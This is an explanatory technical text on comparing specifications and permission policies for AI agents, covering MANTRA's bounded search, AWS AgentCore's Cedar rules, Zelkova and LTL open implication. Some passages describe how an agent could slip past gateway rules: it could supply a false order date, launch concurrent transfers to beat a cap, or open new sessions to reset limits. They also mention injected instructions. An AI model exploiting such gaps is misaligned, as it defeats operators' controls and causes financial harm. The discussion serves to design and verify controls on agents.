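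The theorem does not cover the earlier rule that every agent delegates to exactly one agent, because "for every agent there is an agent" has its quantifiers in the other order. Discarding an agent could then remove the only agent to which another delegates. A function symbol for "the agent to which x delegates" causes the same problem. The theorem also does not cover the refund totals, since addition is a function.

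Sentences of the permitted shape form the Bernays–Schönfinkel class. Some SMT solvers have special procedures for them, although the worst case takes at least exponential time. For first-order sentences in general, no algorithm can always calculate a sufficient model size from S1 and S2. If one could, trying all models up to that size would determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite models. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can do this.

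A search through larger and larger finite models will find a finite counterexample if there is one, but may otherwise run forever. A proof search is guaranteed to find a proof whenever the entailment holds over all models, including infinite ones. Neither search works for the first delegation example, because it has no finite counterexample but does have an infinite one, which rules out a first-order proof. A person can settle the finite case by counting, or a tool can use induction on the number of agents.

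### A bounded search over tool calls

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, uses bounded search to test rules for AI agents. It starts from a written manual, such as a procedure for ordering office equipment, and a list of the tools available to an agent. A language model invents a task and writes a set of checks that a compliant trace of tool calls must pass. A check might require the agent to call one tool before another, or forbid it from calling a certain tool. Separately, the language model writes a world model of the same part of the manual. The world model states when the agent may call each tool and what the call changes.

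The SMT solver Z3 then compares the two artefacts in both directions, over traces of up to 16 calls.

- The forward search looks for a trace that passes all the checks but calls a tool when the world model does not permit it. Such a trace suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model too strict.
- The backward search takes each check in turn. It looks for a trace that fits the world model and passes all the other checks but fails this one, which suggests that the check is too strict or the world model too permissive.

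In one task the agent had to supply a monitor from stock. The first version of the checks required it to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, in either order. The forward search returned a trace that assigned the worker first, which the world model did not permit. A language model acting as judge added a check that the lookup came first, and this removed the conflict.

A conflict in the backward search is weaker evidence of a mistake, because any check that adds a requirement beyond the world model and the other checks will produce a conflict. Anand and colleagues therefore have the judge decide whether to delete the check.

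The researchers allowed up to five rounds of repair. Of 703 tasks generated from six manuals, 297 passed the automatic validation. The researchers inspected these and removed 12, leaving 285, or 41% of the original set. The share kept ranged from 26% for an airline cabin-safety manual to 71% for an airline booking policy. The rest needed human review, which the researchers did not do.

The checks and the world model could agree with each other and both be wrong about the manual, especially since GPT-5.4 wrote both. The researchers read the validated tasks and found none in which GPT-5.4 had made up the same thing in both.

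MANTRA limits trace length to 16 because most of the tasks take only a few steps and longer traces slow the solver down considerably. The paper acknowledges that the search may miss conflicts that need a longer trace. If a system has finitely many states, a sufficient bound can be calculated. The shortest route to a forbidden state never visits a state twice, since cutting out the loop would make it shorter. For example, four yes-or-no variables give 16 states, so any reachable forbidden state can be reached within 15 calls. MANTRA's checks also depend on which calls came earlier, which adds states. Its world models may also contain integers, and then there may be no such bound.

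The search also includes only the tools that a language model judged relevant to that part of the manual, plus a "do nothing" step that allows traces shorter than 16 steps. It cannot find a conflict that involves any other tool, whatever the length of the trace.

Developers can sometimes enforce the search's length limit in the deployment itself. If the runtime stops every agent after 16 calls, and a search over all the available tools finds no counterexample of up to 16 calls, then no trace that can occur is a counterexample. Metere (2026) proposes something similar in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, tying the search length to the number of calls the runtime holds in its buffer.

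## Comparing permission rules for AI agents

Some entailment checks are already part of a commercial product. AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets customers write rules about which tools an AI agent may call and with what arguments. Customers write these rules in Cedar, the policy language used in AWS's $500 refund examples. This policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

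The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, which blocks every call that the rules do not allow. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check happens outside the language model because the model may invent things or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it.

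### How Cedar decides

A Cedar request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action (such as a call to the refund tool), a resource (what the action applies to) and a context (further facts, such as the arguments of the call). Each rule starts with "permit" or "forbid" and describes the requests it applies to. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) used the proof assistant Lean to prove that this design refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a single applicable forbid rule overrides any number of permits.

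*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error. An error can occur, for example, when a rule reads a field that the request lacks. Ignoring a permit rule can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring a forbid rule can allow a request that the rule was meant to block. Cedar therefore includes a validator, which catches most such errors in advance by checking the rules against a schema. The schema lists the actions, the types of principal and resource each action applies to, and the fields of each request. AgentCore generates the schema from the tool descriptions.

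Let P mean "some permit rule applies" and F mean "some forbid rule applies". Cedar allows exactly the requests that satisfy

P ∧ ¬F

so a whole policy set becomes one formula, and an SMT solver can compare two sets.

### The comparison procedure

The method comes from Zelkova, a tool for the older policy language that controls access to AWS's cloud resources. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how Zelkova works. In one of the paper's examples, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everybody read every file in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Y allows everything X allows, but it also lets a stranger read the answers, because its exception covers only students.

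Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit that AWS released in June 2025, does the same for Cedar. To compare an old policy set with a new one:

1. Fix the schema. The tool then runs a separate comparison for each combination of principal type, action and resource type.
2. Translate each set into a formula for "this request is allowed".
3. Search for a request that satisfies allowed_new ∧ ¬allowed_old, which means that only the new set allows it.
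4. Search for a request that satisfies allowed_old ∧ ¬allowed_new, which means that only the old set allows it.
5. Classify the new set according to the results.

| Request that only the new set allows | Request that only the old set allows | The new set is |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | equivalent |
| found | none | more permissive |
| none | found | less permissive |
| found | found | incomparable |

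If step 3 finds nothing, allowed_new entails allowed_old relative to the schema. Each policy set also gives a specification of the agent, namely that the agent's calls go through only if the set allows them. The less permissive set gives the stronger specification.

A model in these searches consists of a request and the stored data about users and resources, since a rule may depend on whether the user belongs to a certain team. A counterexample therefore includes both the request and the data.

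### Two policy sets for refunds

The old set permits refunds of up to 100, but forbids refunds above 50 on unverified orders.

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 50 && !context.verified };
```

An engineer raises the limit to 150 and, to keep the rules simple, forbids all refunds on unverified orders.

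```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 150 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { !context.verified };
```

With a for the amount and v for "the order is verified", the formulas are

allowed_old: a ≤ 100 ∧ ¬(a > 50 ∧ ¬v)

allowed_new: a ≤ 150 ∧ v

The first search looks for a request that the new set allows and the old set refuses. The new set allows a request only if a is at most 150 and the order is verified. The old forbid rule does not apply to verified orders, so the old set refuses such a request only if a is above 100. A refund of 120 on a verified order meets these conditions.

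The second search looks for a request that the old set allows and the new set refuses. The old set allows the request only if the refund amount a is at most 100. The new permit rule covers that amount, so the new set can refuse only because the order is unverified. The old set allows refunds of up to 50 on unverified orders, so a refund of 30 on an unverified order is an example.

The two sets are incomparable, although someone who noticed only the higher limit might have expected "more permissive". The engineer can get any of the four results by changing one or both rules:

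| New permit limit | New forbid rule covers | Compared with the old set |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | all unverified orders | incomparable |
| 100 | all unverified orders | less permissive |
| 150 | unverified orders above 50 | more permissive |
| 100 | unverified orders above 50 | equivalent |

Comparing the two sets does not reveal mistakes that they share. Neither set has a lower limit on refunds, and Cedar's integers include negative numbers, so both allow a refund of −20 on a verified order, which might charge the customer. To find such mistakes, Backes and colleagues write the requirement as a policy and check that the real policy allows nothing more. Here the requirement would permit refunds above 0 and every action other than a refund, so that rules about other tools do not affect the result. The solver would then return the refund of −20 as a counterexample.

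A harmless-looking edit can change what a policy set allows. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing service whose single permit rule lets users view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits this into two permit rules, one for owners and one for image files, and adds a forbid rule for private files. The forbid rule overrides both permits, so owners can no longer see their own private photos, and Cedar Analysis reports that the new set is "less permissive". Applying the private-file exception only to the image-file rule makes the new set equivalent to the original.

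In an AgentCore example, an agent may give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule prohibited, even though the extra condition makes the new rule look stricter.

### Why each edit needs a new comparison

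An empty rule set and one that only forbids refunds on unverified orders are equivalent, because without a permit rule both refuse everything. If the rule "permit refunds of up to 50" is added to each, the first allows a refund of 30 on an unverified order and the second refuses it. Until then, the forbid rule had nothing to block, much like the exception for flagged messages in the email policies with defaults.

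If set B allows everything set A allows, adding the same forbid rule G to both sets keeps this true. G adds the same requirement, "G does not apply", to both formulas, and adding the same requirement to two specifications preserves inclusion.

Adding the same forbid rule to both sets therefore cannot change a "yes" in one direction to a "no", but it can change a "no" to a "yes". In the refund example, adding "forbid refunds above 100" to both sets removes the counterexample of 120, so the new set, which was incomparable with the old one, becomes less permissive than it.

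A team can check whether a future permit rule, added to both sets, could break an inclusion. It adds a rule that permits everything to both sets and runs the comparison again. Every request then matches a permit rule, so each set allows exactly what its forbid rules don't block. Suppose B allows every request that A allows in both comparisons. Then B's forbid rules block only requests that A's forbid rules also block. If the team later adds a permit rule R to both sets, any request that A newly allows matches R and none of A's forbid rules. B's forbid rules don't block it either, so B with R also allows it. The second comparison works roughly like the test for strong equivalence of logic programs, and it would have distinguished the empty set from the one with the dormant forbid rule.

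Changes to the schema can also invalidate a result. Cutler and colleagues replace a rule that permits any action in a list ("write" and "triage") with two rules that each match one of those actions exactly. The two versions are equivalent as long as the schema groups no other actions under either name. If a developer adds a new action under "write", the list rule permits it but the exact rules do not. An AgentCore customer may similarly need to repeat a comparison when a tool changes, even if nobody has edited the rules.

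According to AWS, AgentCore automatically checks for logical errors when a customer generates rules from plain English and again when the customer attaches a policy set to a gateway. If it finds any during attachment, the attachment fails. Several of these checks test for entailment. In one example, a permit rule covers refunds under $100 for gold customers, while a forbid rule covers refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid rule covers every request that the permit rule covers, so the permit rule has no effect.

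AWS points customers to the open-source command-line tool for comparing two versions of a policy set, and recommends the tool for learning, exploration and proof-of-concept work. A team that wants a comparison after every edit may have to add that step to its own release process.

### Evidence that the comparison is correct

Cutler and colleagues claim that their translation from Cedar into SMT formulas is sound, complete and decidable. "Sound" means that if the solver finds no difference between two policy sets, there is none. "Complete" means that any difference it finds could occur under the schema. "Decidable" means that some procedure always reaches an answer, though not necessarily quickly. Under their theorem, which covers equivalence, the solver's formula has no model exactly when the two policy expressions agree on every well-formed input that fits the schema. They say the same underlying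 result covers one-way comparisons.

In Cedar, a team can belong to another team but never to itself, either directly or through other teams. The condition "team A is in team B and team B is in team A" can therefore never be true. A solver that isn't given this fact finds a model with a loop and reports a false counterexample, which makes the analysis incomplete. Stating the fact for all teams requires a quantifier, which makes the problem undecidable and can cause the solver to time out.

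The Cedar compiler instead encodes the fact only for the entities that the policies can refer to, here A and B. This is enough because a Cedar expression reads only finitely many entities, so a loop among the others cannot affect the decision. The idea resembles the small-model theorem.

In 2024 the proof of soundness and completeness was on paper, and Cutler and colleagues were still working on a version that Lean could check. AWS has since said that it has published the Lean proofs with the source code, so outsiders can examine them.

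AWS also says that results "exactly match" how policies behave in production, which is more than the proofs establish. The proofs cover a model of Cedar written in Lean, while a separate Rust program decides real requests. Cutler and colleagues compare the two programs on many random inputs, and this testing has found nearly two dozen bugs. It makes a serious mismatch less likely but cannot rule one out. A "yes" also depends on the correctness of the SMT solver, another large program.

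The translation represents Cedar's integers as 64-bit values, which avoids the mismatch between ideal and machine integers. It also tracks errors that the validator cannot rule out.

The checks were fast enough in the published measurements, all of which come from AWS. Cutler and colleagues timed checks of the action-list rewriting described above on three small example applications. The median time to translate and solve was about 45 to 120 milliseconds for correct rewritings and about 55 to 135 milliseconds for faulty ones. These timings are weak evidence of how fast the checks would be on very large policy sets.

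Zelkova's figures tell us more about daily use, because Backes and colleagues randomly sampled one million questions the service had received. Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. Comparing policies is PSPACE-complete, because they may contain text patterns with wildcards, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. It returns "unknown" if they time out or the policy contains something it cannot handle.

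### When several policies decide together

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but AWS often consults several before it allows access to a resource. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why the separate results cannot simply be combined. In its example, a role called Ace in account 111 requests read access to a storage bucket in account 222. Ace and the bucket each have their own policy.

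| Ace's policy | The bucket's policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | grants access to account 111 | refuse |
| grants access to Ace | none | refuse |
| grants access to Ace | grants access to account 111 | allow |

The bucket's policy grants access to "account 111", which passes the permission on to Ace. Because the policy doesn't grant access to Ace directly, Zelkova reports that it refuses Ace's request. A tool that required both policies to allow the request would therefore get the last row wrong. The model by Barnett and colleagues accounts for this transfer by evaluating the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account.

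The researchers tested the model on about 1,500 cases covering the possible combinations of policy types and decisions, and it agreed with AWS's authorization software on all of them. A program they wrote from AWS's public documentation got two kinds of unusual case wrong, which led AWS to correct the documentation. The tests assumed Zelkova's analysis of individual policies was correct, so they cover only how decisions combine. On one million requests to the new service, the median response took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took at most 349.

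The same difficulty can affect agents. AgentCore's gateway has a role under AWS's older policy language, and the tools behind it may have their own permissions. A Cedar comparison that returns "more permissive" shows only that the gateway's rules allow more requests, which another policy may still block.

### What a rule about one request cannot express

Cedar returns the same decision for the same request, whatever happened before. It therefore can't require an agent to authenticate a customer before retrieving an order, or cap the total of several refunds. Under the old refund rules, an agent could refund 50 on the same unverified order a hundred times, because each request is within the limit.

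In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if, within the past hour, somebody approved the sale of the same number of the same shares. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not support conditions on history, so a team that uses such conditions loses the automatic comparison. AWS gave this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of adding them to Cedar itself.

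In principle, a team could still compare two such policy sets by treating the result of each history condition as an unknown value. The solver would then consider every combination of results that can occur, and some that cannot. By the carry-over rule, a "yes" would be sound, but a "no" might depend on a combination that cannot occur.

History conditions also have to count the right events. InfoQ describes AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can start three transfers of $2,000 at once, and all of them pass because none has finished when the gateway checks the others. If the rule adds up requested transfers instead, it blocks the third. The history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so a per-session limit does not cap a caller's total across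 sessions.

Neither language describes what an allowed call does. Two equivalent policy sets can both allow calls to a refund tool that mistakenly pays every customer twice, and the shop would lose money under either one.

The rules also cannot check whether the arguments are true. AWS distinguishes between the inputs of a tool call, which the language model writes, and facts from the user's login token, which the model cannot alter. But one of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool's input. Unless something checks the date against the shop's records, an agent can get past the rule by giving a recent date for an old order. The "verified" field in the refund example has the same weakness if the agent fills it in.

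## Comparing temporal specifications

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is the standard language for rules about the order of events, such as "authenticate the customer before retrieving the order". According to *Open Implication* (Greimel, 2007), LTL was meant for computations with no end state to describe, and it suits programs that may run forever, such as operating systems.

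The models of an LTL formula are traces, which in standard LTL are always infinite. Each step of a trace lists the basic facts true at that step, such as "request" or "answer". The formulas use ordinary logic plus a few operators that refer to later steps.

| Formula | What it means at a given step |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next step |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step |
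| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q ("until") | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| p W q ("weak until") | p U q holds, or p holds forever and q may never come |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step. The authentication rule becomes "¬retrieve W authenticate". It uses W because the customer may never authenticate, in which case the agent must never retrieve the order.

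### Searching for a shared trace

Take these two rules:

S1: G(request → X answer)

S2: G(request → F answer)

S1 requires an answer at the step after every request, and S2 requires an answer at some point. To check whether S1 entails S2, a tool turns S1 and "not S2" into automata and tests whether any trace satisfies both. Such a trace would be a counterexample. The tool cannot try traces one by one because there are infinitely many, each infinitely long.

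An automaton here is a finite set of states, with rules for moving between them as it reads a trace step by step. It accepts a trace if some permitted sequence of moves passes through a marked state infinitely often. (This kind is a Büchi automaton.)

The automaton for S1 has two states, both marked.

- Free: no answer is due. A step with a request leads to Due, and any other step leads back to Free.
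- Due: the current step must contain an answer, or the automaton rejects the trace. If the step also contains a request, the automaton stays in Due. Otherwise it returns to Free.

"Not S2" is F(request ∧ G ¬answer), which means that at some step there is a request, and there is no answer from that step on. Its automaton also has two states, and only the second is marked.

- Waiting: the automaton may stay here whatever the step contains. At a step with a request and no answer, it may also move to Silent.
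- Silent: the automaton stays here as long as there is no answer, and rejects the trace at the first one.

The tool now runs both automata on the same trace and searches the pairs of states they can reach.

1. The automata start in Free and Waiting.
2. The second automaton accepts only if it reaches Silent, which it can do only at a step with a request and no answer. The first automaton cannot be in Due at that step, because it would reject. So it is in Free, and the request moves it to Due.
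3. At the next step, the first automaton needs an answer and the second needs there to be none.

No trace gets past step 3, so S1 entails S2. There are only four pairs of states, but the result covers traces of every length, unlike a search of traces with up to sixteen tool calls.

S2 does not entail S1. A trace with a request, an empty step, an answer and then nothing forever satisfies S2 but violates S1. So does a trace whose only request gets its answer in the same step, because "eventually" includes the present and "next" does not. Both counterexamples consist of a finite beginning followed by a loop. If any counterexample exists, there is one of this form, because the two automata have finitely many pairs of states and must eventually repeat one.

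A formula with m symbols may need an automaton with up to 4^m states, which is about a trillion for m = 20. A tool can save memory by generating states only as it needs them and discarding them afterwards. Entailment in LTL is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be decided using an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the formulas, and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory. *Open Implication* (Greimel, Bloem and colleagues, 2008), a paper based on the thesis, credits this result to Sistla and Clarke (1985), who proved it for deciding whether a formula is true of every trace. That is the same problem, since S1 entails S2 exactly when "S1 → S2" is true of every trace.

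### Runs that end

Most agent sessions end, so their traces are finite, and some entailments differ from those over infinite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies LTL over finite traces. X p is always false at the last step because there is no next step, and F p requires p to hold by the last step.

Let p be "the accounts balance", and compare these rules:

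S1: GF p (always eventually p)

S2: FG p (eventually always p)

On infinite traces, S1 requires the accounts to balance infinitely often, while S2 requires them to balance at every step from some point on. If the accounts balance only at every second step, S1 is true and S2 is false, so S1 does not entail S2.

On finite traces, S1 and S2 entail each other because both are true exactly when p holds at the last step. S1 requires "eventually p" at every step. No steps follow the last one, so p must hold there, and if it does, "eventually p" is true at every earlier step too. S2 requires p to hold from some step until the end, so p must hold at the last step. If it does, S2 is true because that step can be the starting point.

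Other entailments hold on infinite traces but fail on finite ones. Suppose one rule is "if a refund is followed by another step, that step is a log entry", and a second is "every refund is followed by a log entry". An infinite trace always has another step, so the first rule entails the second on infinite traces. But a finite session that ends with a refund satisfies the first rule and violates the second. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) distinguishes the two readings of "next" with separate operators, which are equivalent only on infinite traces.

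A common shortcut is to extend each finite trace to an infinite one with an "end" event that repeats forever while all other facts are false, so that a tool for infinite traces can run the check. The extension makes no difference to S2 in the earlier pair, "every request is eventually answered", because it adds no requests or answers. But a session in which p always holds satisfies G p, while its extended trace does not, because p is false after the end. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, found that the common patterns in planning and business-process rules often keep their meaning under the extension, and suggested that this is why researchers had wrongly assumed that the extension always works. The fix is to confine each operator to the steps before the end, so that G p, for example, becomes G(p ∨ end).

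Finite traces are the right models for an agent session that ends normally. On these traces, "every request is eventually answered" means that the agent answers each request before the session ends, which is what a customer would expect. Infinite traces better describe a service that handles one session after another with no planned end. If an answer may arrive in a later session, the rule should be specified for the service rather than for each session.

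A session interrupted by a crash or a time limit needs more care. If it stops a second after a request arrives, finite-trace LTL counts the rule that requests must be answered as broken, though the agent may have been about to answer. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (Bombardelli and Tonetta, 2023) uses a weak semantics for such runs, which treats every basic statement as true after the interruption. The session then satisfies the rule. A refund before verification would still violate a rule against it, because the refund happened before the interruption.

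The weak semantics also has a problem, because it makes "every request is eventually answered" true of all interrupted runs. On those runs, every specification entails it, including one that lets the agent ignore everybody. Bombardelli and Tonetta therefore apply the weak semantics to the individual components of a system but state the requirement for the whole. In one of their examples, one component tries to send a message over a network and may stop running, and another reports a failure if the first has been trying for too long. The whole system still satisfies "every message is eventually delivered or reported as failed", even if the sender stops for good.

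De Giacomo and Vardi show that the comparison remains PSPACE-complete when traces are finite, so this restriction does not make it easier in the worst case. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), Fionda and Greco showed in 2018 that finding a satisfying trace becomes NP-complete if its length is bounded.

### Traces and systems

A system satisfies a temporal specification when all its traces do. One can therefore compare S1 and S2 by asking whether every trace that satisfies S1 also satisfies S2, or whether every system that satisfies S1 also satisfies S2.

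A "yes" for traces gives a "yes" for systems, because every trace of a system that satisfies S1 then satisfies S2 as well.

The reverse holds if any single trace can itself be a system. If S1 does not entail S2, some trace t satisfies S1 and violates S2. The system whose only trace is t also satisfies S1 and violates S2, so entailment fails for systems too. The argument still works if systems must have finitely many states, because t can be chosen to be a finite beginning followed by a loop, which a finite-state machine can produce.

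A program that runs without outside input can have just one trace, but an agent that talks to customers has more than one because the customers choose some of what happens. Its specification has inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. The system must accept any sequence of inputs, so it has at least one trace for each sequence, and it must choose each output before receiving later inputs. A counterexample trace may therefore be one that no system satisfying S1 can produce.

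A specification S1 open-implies a specification S2 when every system that meets S1 in every environment also meets S2 in every environment. Greimel and colleagues introduced this relation with two examples about arbiters, which are circuits that receive requests and send acknowledgements.

The first comes from a verification project at the chip maker STMicroelectronics:

- R1: from some time on, the total number of requests equals the total number of acknowledgements.
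- R2: the total number of acknowledgements never exceeds the total number of requests.

R1 does not entail R2 on traces. If the arbiter sends an acknowledgement, a request arrives afterwards, and nothing else ever happens, the totals are equal from then on, but the acknowledgement came before the request.

But no arbiter that takes that risk can meet R1. If the acknowledgements exceed the requests in some run, the environment can stop sending requests. The arbiter cannot take back an acknowledgement, so the totals will never be equal again and R1 fails. An arbiter that meets R1 in every environment must therefore wait for requests, and so it meets R2.

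The second example has requests r and acknowledgements a:

S1: GF r → G(a → X(¬a U r))

S2: G(a → X(¬a W r))

S2 forbids a second acknowledgement until there has been a new request. S1 forbids it only if requests keep arriving forever. S2 entails S1 on traces, because W and U are equivalent when another request always comes. S1 does not entail S2, because a trace with two acknowledgements in a row and no requests violates S2 but satisfies S1, whose condition that requests keep arriving is false.

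The two specifications are equivalent for systems. If an arbiter sends a second acknowledgement with no request in between, the environment can still send requests forever afterwards, which makes the left side of S1 true and the right side false. An arbiter that meets S1 therefore never sends that second acknowledgement, so it also meets S2. Greimel and colleagues point out that S2 is easier to check and much easier to use for synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification.

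### Clairvoyant traces

Both counterexamples satisfy S1 by luck. Greimel and colleagues call a trace that satisfies S1 *clairvoyant* if, at some step, the system chooses an output after which no strategy could guarantee S1 for all possible inputs. In the trace for R1, this happens at the step with the early acknowledgement.

Some specifications, such as "a ↔ X r", have only clairvoyant traces. This one requires an acknowledgement now if and only if a request arrives at the next step. Every sequence of inputs has a correct sequence of outputs, but a system would need the next input in advance to choose its first output correctly.

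S1 open-implies S2 exactly when every trace that satisfies S1 and violates S2 is clairvoyant. This theorem identifies where the two comparisons differ. It follows from the fact that a trace satisfying S1 is not clairvoyant exactly when some system that meets S1 can produce it.

To prove this, first suppose that a system meeting S1 produces the trace. After each output in the trace, the system itself is a strategy that guarantees S1 for all later inputs, so the trace is not clairvoyant. Now suppose that the trace is not clairvoyant. Consider a system that follows the trace as long as the inputs match it and, at the first input that differs, switches to a strategy that still guarantees S1. Such a strategy exists because the trace is not clairvoyant. This system meets S1 and can produce the trace.

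The theorem now follows in two steps. If some counterexample trace is not clairvoyant, a system meeting S1 can produce it, and that system violates S2. Conversely, if a system meets S1 but not S2, one of its traces violates S2. Because the system meets S1, this trace satisfies S1 and is not clairvoyant.

Whether an open implication is enough depends on the evidence for S1. An engineer with a proof that the arbiter meets R1 in every environment can conclude that it meets R2, but an auditor who has only a log that satisfies R1 cannot. For example, the log "acknowledgement, request" satisfies R1 because it ends with equal totals, but it violates R2. A badly designed arbiter can produce this log if the environment happens to send a request after the early acknowledgement. Drawing conclusions from individual runs, as in monitoring, therefore requires entailment between traces.

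### How to check open implication

The algorithm by Greimel and colleagues removes the clairvoyant traces and then makes the usual comparison.

1. Build an automaton that accepts the systems that meet S1. It reads a system as a tree, with a branch for each possible input at each step.
2. Find its live states, which are those from which some system can still meet S1.
3. Turn the automaton into one that reads single traces. Keep a move only if its output leads to a live state for every input that could have arrived at that step.
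4. Convert the result to a Büchi automaton.
5. Build a Büchi automaton for "not S2".
6. Test whether the two automata accept a common trace.

In the second arbiter example, repeating an acknowledgement when no request arrives leads to a state that is not live, because requests might keep coming afterwards. Step 3 deletes that move, which removes every counterexample. If step 6 does find a common trace, some system that meets S1 can produce it, so S1 does not open-imply S2.

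In the worst case, the running time grows doubly exponentially with n, the length of S1. It grows roughly as 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of S2. Greimel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential growth, because S1 open-implies "false" exactly when no system can meet S1, and deciding whether any system can meet an LTL specification already takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In the thesis, Greimel called open implication for full LTL "mainly of theoretical interest right now".

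The case study therefore uses a smaller language, Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). Its specifications have the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees" (the next section covers contracts in this form). Each specification defines a game between the environment and the system, and a tool can calculate the winning region, the set of positions from which the system can always meet the specification. To compare S1 with S2, the tool combines the two games and looks for a run that never leaves S1's winning region, satisfies S1 and violates S2. The number of steps grows with the cube of the size of S1's game and the square of the size of the combined game.

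Greimel and colleagues implemented this in Anzu, a synthesis tool, and applied it to an arbiter for ARM's AMBA AHB bus. The bus connects components of a chip, and the components that request access to it are called masters. Anzu could construct an arbiter for up to 7 masters from the old specification, but ran out of memory for more. With a new specification and 2 GB of memory, it could construct one for 15. The new specification had been published without a proof that it was a valid replacement for the old one.

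The tool showed that the new specification open-implies the old one, so any arbiter built from the new specification also meets the old. Where arbiters could be built from both, comparing the specifications and building from the new one took less time in total than building from the old one. The new circuits were also much smaller. This is one design from researchers who had worked on both specifications, so it shows that the method can help but not how often.

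### Specifications that no system can meet

If no system can meet S1, then S1 open-implies every specification, because no system could be a counterexample. Similarly, a contradictory specification entails every specification in the ordinary sense, but a specification can be impossible to implement without being contradictory.

Consider two rules for a refund agent, where the manager's approval and the condition of the goods are inputs:

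- A: every refund receives a manager's approval at some later step.
- B: the agent pays a refund whenever the goods are faulty.

If the agent pays a refund, the manager may never approve it, and the agent can't change that. So the only agents that meet rule A whatever the manager does are those that never pay refunds. Rule A alone therefore open-implies "the agent never pays a refund", which its author is unlikely to have intended.

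With B added, no agent can meet the specification, since a customer may return faulty goods. A and B together therefore open-imply both S2 and its negation, as well as "the agent pays every customer a million euros". A satisfiability check would not detect this, because there are many traces in which the manager approves every refund. A team should first check that some system can meet S1. In the algorithm above, no system can if the automaton's starting state is not live.

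Whether one specification open-implies another can depend on timing. Greimel's thesis distinguishes Mealy machines, whose output may depend on the input at the same step, from Moore machines, whose output may depend only on earlier inputs. A Mealy machine can meet R1 by acknowledging each request in the step it arrives. A Moore machine cannot meet R1, because the environment can send a request exactly when the machine does not send an acknowledgement, so the totals never stay equal. Over Moore machines, R1 therefore open-implies R2 only because it open-implies every specification. Every Moore machine is also a Mealy machine, so by the carry-over rule, if one specification open-implies another over Mealy machines, it also does so over Moore machines.

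### Relaxing a specification

Entailment also orders specifications by strength, which can guide the weakening of one that has turned out to be too demanding. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, order LTL formulas this way by comparing the traces that satisfy them. They start with an implementable specification and an observed run that breaks one of the specification's assumptions about the environment. They then look for weaker assumptions that allow the run, while weakening the guarantees as little as possible and keeping the specification implementable.

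In their example, an arbiter serves two masters on the assumption that nobody ever locks the bus, written G a. One guarantee is that the arbiter grants no access while the bus is locked. Somebody then locks it. An earlier repair method by Buckworth and colleagues dropped both the assumption and that guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues name two weaker assumptions that would have saved all the guarantees:

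- G((g1 ∨ g2) → a): nobody locks the bus while either master has access.
- GF a: the bus always becomes available again.

G a entails both, but neither of the two entails the other. A bus locked forever and never granted satisfies only the first, and a bus locked briefly during an access can satisfy only the second.

The observed run is finite, so it violates GF a in finite-trace LTL if it ends while the bus is locked. Georgescu and colleagues therefore use weak operators, which allow for the bus becoming available after the recording stops. In all five of their case studies, they found a repair that kept every original guarantee.

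Their order compares traces rather than systems. In the second arbiter example, S1 is strictly weaker than S2 in this order, although the same systems meet both. Relaxing a specification may therefore allow no new systems.

### Time, several runs and probability

LTL cannot express a deadline in seconds, a comparison between two customers' conversations or a 1% limit on the risk of failure. Entailment is often undecidable in languages that can express these things. Researchers usually state such results for satisfiability, the problem of whether a formula has a model, but the results also apply to entailment because a formula has no model exactly when it entails "false".

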